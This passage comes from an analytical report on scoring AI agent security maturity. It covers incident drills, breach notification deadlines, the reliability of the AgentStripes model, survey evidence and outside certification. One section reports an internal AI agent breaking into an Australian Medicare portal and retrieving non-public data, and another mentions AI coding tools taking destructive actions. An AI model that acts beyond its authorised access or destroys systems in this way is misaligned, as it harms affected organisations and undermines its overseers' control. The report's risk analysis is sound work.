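Under the SANS rule on evidence, undocumented claims score at most 2, and a written plan is enough to lift that limit. HITRUST, which certifies firms' information security, has a requirement on AI incidents that separates whether a procedure exists from whether the firm has implemented it. To check implementation, an assessor can look at whether the firm has added threats such as data poisoning to its playbooks and to its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. High Table's *ISO 27001 Annex A 5.26 Response to information security incidents*, a consultancy's guide to a widely used security standard, similarly tells AI companies to keep dated records of their drills.

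A tabletop exercise can show that staff know their roles and have the authority to act, but it doesn't test whether the off switch works. The insurer should therefore also attack a copy of its agent without telling the staff on duty when the attack will start. The record should include the date, the scenario, when the first alert came, when refunds stopped, and anything that failed. Staff should also reconstruct the attack from the logs alone. If something failed, the plan should not count as full evidence until the insurer has fixed the problem and repeated that part of the exercise.

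The firm should also practise handling incidents reported by its suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend an exercise in which a supplier reports an incident and the customer measures how well it receives the notice, assesses the effects and responds. For the insurer, the supplier could be the company that hosts its model.

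### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows why notification needs its own measure. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

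The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The final row comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
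| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement makes the news | 97 |

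OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Neither the SANS descriptions for question 14 nor the Alliance's summary of its Incident Response category mentions notification. A firm that tracked its detection and containment times could therefore claim a SANS score of 4 even if a victim waited a month to hear from it. An assessor should also measure time to notify, from detection until someone responsible at the affected organisation has read the message.

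This interpretation matters because OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The address was suitable for reporting a software flaw, but a company whose own agent has broken in should also phone.

Services Australia would not score well either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The Australian National Audit Office had earlier audited the agency's incident management and made ten recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. According to the same audit, 82% of government entities assessed themselves as having an incident response plan.

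OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing, promised immediate notice in future, and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Early notices will sometimes be wrong, but they let the recipient close a vulnerability while the sender is still investigating.

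### Which deadlines are in force

No Australian law set a deadline for OpenAI's notice. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could decide whether to notify. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory. The review it commissioned recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

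Several existing deadlines can apply when AI is involved, but only California's is specific to AI. The Australian rule in the table comes from the consultancy Protiviti (2026). PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response* gives the limit under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | A breach of that data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
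| Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million, and some operators of critical infrastructure | A ransom or extortion payment | 72 hours after paying or learning of the payment |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

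Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay the rules for such systems, so providers have to check which start date applies. A support agent that pays small refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a system that prices life or health insurance would. Meghnagi and colleagues add that NIS2 and DORA, EU laws on the security of essential services and financial firms, may require notice of incidents involving AI.

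If the insurer has European customers and its agent sends one customer's file to a stranger, the relevant limit is the GDPR's 72 hours. That period starts when the insurer becomes aware of the breach, so poor detection delays the legal deadline as well as the response. The insurer may send details later, but it will still have to establish whose files the attacker obtained.

### Why the insurer's 3 needs a footnote

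Suppose the insurer has a playbook for a hijacked agent, and the person on call is allowed to switch the agent off without asking a manager. A trace identifier links each email to the agent's steps and tool calls, and the playbook divides cases between the security team and the developers. In the latest unannounced exercise, staff noticed the attack after 30 minutes and stopped it 15 minutes later. This fits the SANS description of a score of 3. A 4 requires the insurer to track these times, and one exercise is not enough for that.

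The weakness is that the agent shares a login with support staff. The trace identifiers appear in the agent's logs, but the payment system records only which login requested a refund. If a $50 refund has no matching trace, a clerk, someone with a stolen password, or the agent during a logging fault may have sent it. The insurer meets the description of a 3 but would have to answer "no" to question 14 itself, because it cannot prove who acted.

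A strict assessor could lower the score to 2. A 3 is also reasonable, because the procedures work and the login has already reduced the agent permissions score to 1. But the report should state the exception beside the incident response score, because a regulator or customer who reads only that score will expect an audit trail that the insurer cannot produce.

The shared login also makes containment harder. If an attacker steals the password, the insurer can change it to stop the attack, but this locks out every clerk who uses the login until they receive the new one. If the agent had its own login, the insurer could revoke its access while the clerks continued to work.

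## Are the scores reliable, and do they predict incidents?

A score is reliable if two competent assessors who examine the same firm reach roughly the same result. It is valid, in the sense that matters most to buyers and insurers, if firms with higher scores have fewer or smaller incidents. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, two assessors who counted a firm's security policies would agree on the number, but the number might be unrelated to attacks.

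The insurer's assessor gave the agent 4 in threat modelling, 4 in input and output controls and 3 in incident response. A stricter assessor could argue for 3, 3 and 2, which would lower the plain mean from 3.0 to 2.4 for the same agent.

Published figures on how much assessors disagree are rare. Naik and colleagues examined the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that reported how well assessors agreed on its levels. In October 2026 they reported these figures for their own model, AgentStripes, along with several unflattering results.

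### How AgentStripes assigns a level

Naik and colleagues' AgentStripes rates a single release of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". An assessment covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as whether a run can go on without limit and whether someone can trace it afterwards. Each capability scores 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). The strength of the evidence gets a separate grade, and each grade has a credit.

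| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| None that the assessor could use | 0 |
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| Tests in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 |
| Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

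A capability's score is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for the evidence. If the insurer's documentation describes a strong filter and nobody checks the code, the filter scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. An adequate filter that the assessor finds in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. A control that is only described can therefore score slightly higher than a weaker one confirmed in the code, which is one reason Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

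The total is a weighted mean of these results on a 100-point scale, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for high, medium and low severity. The agent earns a stripe for every 12.5 points, and gates then limit how many stripes it keeps.

| Stripes | Minimum score | What the gates require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 12.5 | A documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, described tools and protected secrets, each rated at least 1 |
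| 2 | 25 | Every safety capability rated at least 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5 and 50 | Safety behaviours shown in the developer's runs |
| 5 and 6 | 62.5 and 75 | Safety behaviours shown in a rerunnable suite or the assessor's sandbox |
| 7 | 87.5 | Safety behaviours shown in independent tests |

The safety capabilities are limits on runs, visible failures, separation of untrusted input, control of consequential actions, protected secrets and, for agents that run code, isolated execution. The insurer's agent can pay any number of refunds of up to $50 without approval, so an assessor would probably rate its control of consequential actions at 1. That would limit the agent to one stripe, whatever its total score.

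The staff login, the insurer's worst weakness, would not lower its score. Least privilege is among the 40 capabilities, but Naik and colleagues class it as "emerging", and emerging capabilities count only when they raise the score. They plan to count least privilege normally in the next version.

### The trial on 30 public agents

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public Python repositories, each with at least 500 GitHub stars and recent activity. Software gathered basic facts about each agent and assembled a dossier of up to 90,000 characters from its code and documentation. Three language-model judges then rated every capability and quoted the lines that supported each rating. The software discarded any quote it could not find in the files. Each capability received the median rating, or stayed unassessed if it had fewer than two accepted ratings.

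Nobody ran the agents, so the evidence went no further than code, and the gates by design limited every agent to two stripes. Of the 30 agents, 17 received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level, with nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two.

Those 12 results reflect the assessment more than the agents. Across the sample, the judges did not assess 22 ratings that a gate depended on. In every case, the material they needed was in the repository but not in the dossier. It was usually a code file, and in three cases it was a section of the README that the length limit had cut off.

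The repeat assessments gave very different results depending on whether the dossier stayed the same.

| Comparison | Agents with the same level | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| New judges, same dossier | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| Different judges, dossier from a different version of the software | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

A kappa of 0.09 is close to chance agreement. The individual ratings were much more consistent, with the two panels giving identical ratings in 84% of the cases where both gave one. But when a panel could not see the file that contained a safeguard, it left that capability unassessed, and a single unassessed capability can change a gate. Human assessors could face the same problem. For example, an assessor who read the insurer's filter code but never asked whose login the agent uses would give the insurer a better result for permissions than one who asked.

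Even the 27 of 30 probably overstates reliability. All the judges were versions of Claude working from the same instructions, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, and no human rated the agents for comparison. Agreement also varied by subject. When one judge found that an agent ran code without adequate isolation, another judge agreed 88% of the time, but agreement was 42% for findings about separation of untrusted input, the capability most closely related to prompt injection.

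To test which settings mattered, Naik and colleagues then varied the credits, weights and stripe width at random 2,000 times. The stripes earned by score changed for a median of 9 agents, but the final level never changed for more than one. Lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels. The levels therefore depended mainly on the thresholds, which Naik and colleagues had set by their own judgement, without outside experts.

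They also revised the rules after seeing the trial's results. The earlier rules ignored unassessed capabilities at the gates, and they gave 26 agents one stripe, four agents two and none zero. Under the final rules, the lower end of the range is zero stripes for nine agents, one stripe for 20 agents and two stripes for one agent. Publishing these figures makes the trial more informative than a model that comes with none, but the trial cannot confirm rules that were revised after its results were seen.

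Naik and colleagues say that the settings are uncalibrated and the levels have not yet been validated. They propose a study to test whether higher-scoring agents fail less often when tools and networks break, and whether agents held back by the safety gate commit more violations under authorised attack. Until someone completes the study, they write, "any statement that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported".

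### What supports the other models

Most of the other models rely on expert opinion. Practitioners reviewed the SANS model, the public commented on AISMM's structure, and Mok and colleagues used an expert panel in addition to their check against ATLAS case studies. Reviewers can find a missing topic or an ambiguous sentence, but they can't establish by discussion how much a control reduces losses.

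Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a framework from outside security that scores agents on cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who lead deployments in companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This is useful evidence that the scores match experienced people's judgment, but those ratings were also judgments of readiness, not counts of failures.

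*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which defines five levels across 12 areas of governance and is mainly concerned with agent sprawl, the uncontrolled spread of redundant or unsupervised agents. The paper tests the model in 750 simulation runs covering five business scenarios at each level. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1, and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. The differences between levels were large and statistically significant.

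These figures come from a simulation, not from observations of companies. The builder of a simulation has to specify how governance affects incidents, and the result follows largely from those rules. More runs would make the result more statistically significant without adding any information about real firms. A simulation is a reasonable first step because it can show that a theory is coherent and how its parts interact. It does not give good reason to expect that a real firm moving from Level 1 to Level 4 would avoid 96% of its incidents.

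Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, criticise reliance on simulation and use public records instead. Their model gives most of the weight to an organisation's weakest layer of control. All 35 public deployments they scored were in the lowest band, so the scale cannot yet distinguish safer deployments from riskier ones. The low scores may also partly reflect missing information, because companies seldom publish their internal controls.

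### Surveys of maturity and incidents

Vendor surveys do count incidents at real firms, but they rely on what respondents remember and report. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, most of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, gave each organisation one point for each of 11 controls, such as a way to terminate an AI agent. Of the organisations with at most two controls, 91% reported an AI incident in the past year, compared with 34% of those with nine or more.

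The top group has only 32 organisations, so 34% is about 11 of them if the rate refers to the whole group. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 20% to 52%. Even the upper end is far below 91%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The quality of the answers is a bigger worry. Respondents reported their own controls, though Kiteworks presents its score as more objective than self-reported confidence because it counts controls. Two of the 11 points depend on what the organisation sends to its log-management system, which 49% of respondents could not identify without asking a colleague. Kiteworks also discloses that 33% of respondents said they forward logs of AI access but only 29% said they generate any, so some of these answers must be wrong. It puts the share with an agent off switch at 30% in one place and 21% in another.

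Each person also described both the controls and the incidents. Someone who has recently dealt with an incident may rate the organisation's controls more harshly, and this alone would produce some of the pattern. However, Kiteworks notes that organisations with weak controls detect fewer of their incidents, in which case the true gap would be wider than the reported one.

A survey of 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers for the consultancy Kroll (2026), conducted in November and December 2025, found a similar pattern. Over two years, AI incidents affected 89% of firms with very low security maturity and 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll did not explain in its announcement how it rated maturity. Even if better security explained the whole difference, more than half of the firms with very high maturity still had an incident, so a high rating would be a poor predictor of what happens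 to any one firm.

How much AI a firm uses could distort either comparison. Netwrix, another security vendor, found a 43% breach rate among organisations that adopted AI fastest and an 11% rate where AI had not significantly expanded accounts, automations or the complexity of access, according to *How AI is Changing Security Risks*. If fast adopters made up 80% of low-scoring firms and 20% of high-scoring ones, and the score made no difference to breach risk, Netwrix's rates would still give breach rates of 36.6% for low-scoring firms and 17.4% for high-scoring ones. A high score would appear to roughly halve the risk. If high-scoring firms adopt AI faster, the distortion could instead hide a real benefit.

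Breach studies have a different problem, the lack of a comparison group. For the 2026 edition of IBM's annual study, the Ponemon Institute examined 602 breached organisations. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Without a comparison with organisations that had no breach, this figure doesn't show that access controls reduce risk, because 92% of those organisations may also lack them.

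Some surveys use "predictor" for outcomes other than incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), based on a survey with Google Cloud, is about how ready organisations are to use AI, not about attacks.

### What a convincing study would need

No published study appears to have scored firms on an AI security maturity model and then tracked which ones had incidents. The surveys above come closest, but all of them were retrospective.

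A better study would have outside assessors score firms at the start, then count incidents over the next year or two from a source other than the firms. It would compare firms that use similar amounts of AI in similar ways. Insurers are well placed to do this because they already collect questionnaires about safeguards and pay claims.

The study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of low-scoring firms and 5% of high-scoring firms made a claim in a year, researchers would need about 430 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller effects or rarer claims would require many more firms. The study would also have to use one version of the scoring model throughout, which is awkward when the models are new and their writers expect to revise them.

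### Who checked the claim?

Saleme raises a different objection, using OWASP's adoption grid. Two firms could both place themselves at the highest level of governance, one on the word of its own red team and the other after an independent assessment with evidence that outsiders can reproduce. Both would appear in the same cell because the level records what each firm claims, so a buyer cannot tell from it who checked the claim.

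Saleme compares this with SOC 2, a widely used audit report on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. At the insurer, a Type I auditor might confirm on one day in June that an alert for unusual refunds exists and that someone is responsible for it. A Type II auditor would sample alerts from the previous six months and check whether staff responded.

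The comparison is useful, but it combines two distinctions. An outside auditor writes both types of SOC 2 report, and the types differ in whether they cover only the design of controls or also their operation. Whether the firm or an outsider did the checking is a separate distinction. If a firm tests its own alerts for six months and an outsider spends an afternoon reading policies, the firm's test would in some respects be better evidence.

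The SANS limit of 2 for undocumented claims partly answers the objection, since it rewards firms for having proof. But respondents apply the limit themselves, and a document is better evidence of how a control was designed than of how it operates. The AgentStripes trial had the same problem. Of the 22 agents that passed the gate for one stripe, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one of the required capabilities. If the gates had required evidence from code for everything except the documented purpose, 12 of the 30 levels would have changed.

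Better records may not be enough either. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the assumption that a firm with logs can answer an auditor's questions the "container fallacy". In three public incidents in which AI coding tools carried out destructive actions, records showed the destruction, but no single record established under what rules anyone had authorised it. Similarly, the insurer keeps trace identifiers but cannot prove who sent a refund through the shared login. Solozobov's method checks whether the records are sufficient to answer each question. Its trial on 140 synthetic scenarios and three real incidents tested only whether the method runs, and Solozobov says it is "not external validation".

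Naik and colleagues say every AgentStripes result should state the date, the range of possible levels, the strength of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a user of the agent or an independent party. They do not accept a number of stripes alone. Other models could adopt this rule without changing their scoring.

### Certification by an outside party

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires more than a questionnaire. According to Sensiba, one of its auditors, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's live code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. BSI, the British standards body, audits the policies and processes around the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance says that red-teaming is repeated every quarter, and it lets certified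 companies display the result in its public registry of security assessments.

| Result | Who checks | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| SANS questionnaire | The firm itself | Its own documents, for any answer above 2 |
| SOC 2 Type I | An outside auditor | The design of controls at one date |
| SOC 2 Type II | An outside auditor | The design of controls and how they worked over a period |
| AIUC-1 | Outside auditors and testers | Code, configuration, logs, policies and the agent's responses to hostile prompts |

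The first certificates are already in use. In May 2026 Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for accounting and advisory firms, announced that its agents had passed an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). A customer learns more from this audit than from a supplier's own claim to be at Level 4, because someone outside the company attacked the agents and read their configuration. If the insurer applied for a certificate, an auditor would have a good chance of noticing the shared login.

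Supporters also argue that testing backed by insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a financial stake in getting it right. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Danny Manimbo of Schellman, presents this argument. Such a stake is a better incentive than most audits have, but it depends on who bears the loss. An auditor who charges a fee and pays no claims has the usual reason to keep the client happy. An underwriter loses money on a bad agent but also earns premiums by insuring more agents.

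Nearly all the published praise for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, its auditors and certified companies. Outside certification has improved the evidence behind the claim, but it hasn't yet shown that certified agents are safer, because no published figures appear to compare their incidents with those of similar uncertified agents. A certificate can also go out of date between quarterly tests if the developer changes the agent every week.

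### The score as a planning tool

Many people who write scoring models would say they never meant to predict incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance calls AISMM a set of guidelines, and OWASP lets each firm using SAMM set its own targets. Naik and colleagues intend AgentStripes to help developers decide what to improve and reviewers see which safeguards an agent has. They explicitly exclude using it to approve an agent for deployment, rank agents publicly or predict incidents.

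This is a good defence for private use. A planning tool has to identify the right work to do next, which is easier than scoring the whole firm reliably. The strict and generous assessors disagreed about the insurer's mean score, but both scored agent permissions lowest, so the insurer would start with the same repair either way.

The defence has limits, though, because choosing what to fix first still involves a small prediction that the fix will reduce harm. That prediction can be wrong, as with the insurer's step from 1 to 2 for agent permissions, which leaves the possible loss unchanged.

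The defence also fails once a supplier puts its level in a sales document, because the buyer will read that level as a statement about risk, whatever the model was meant to measure.
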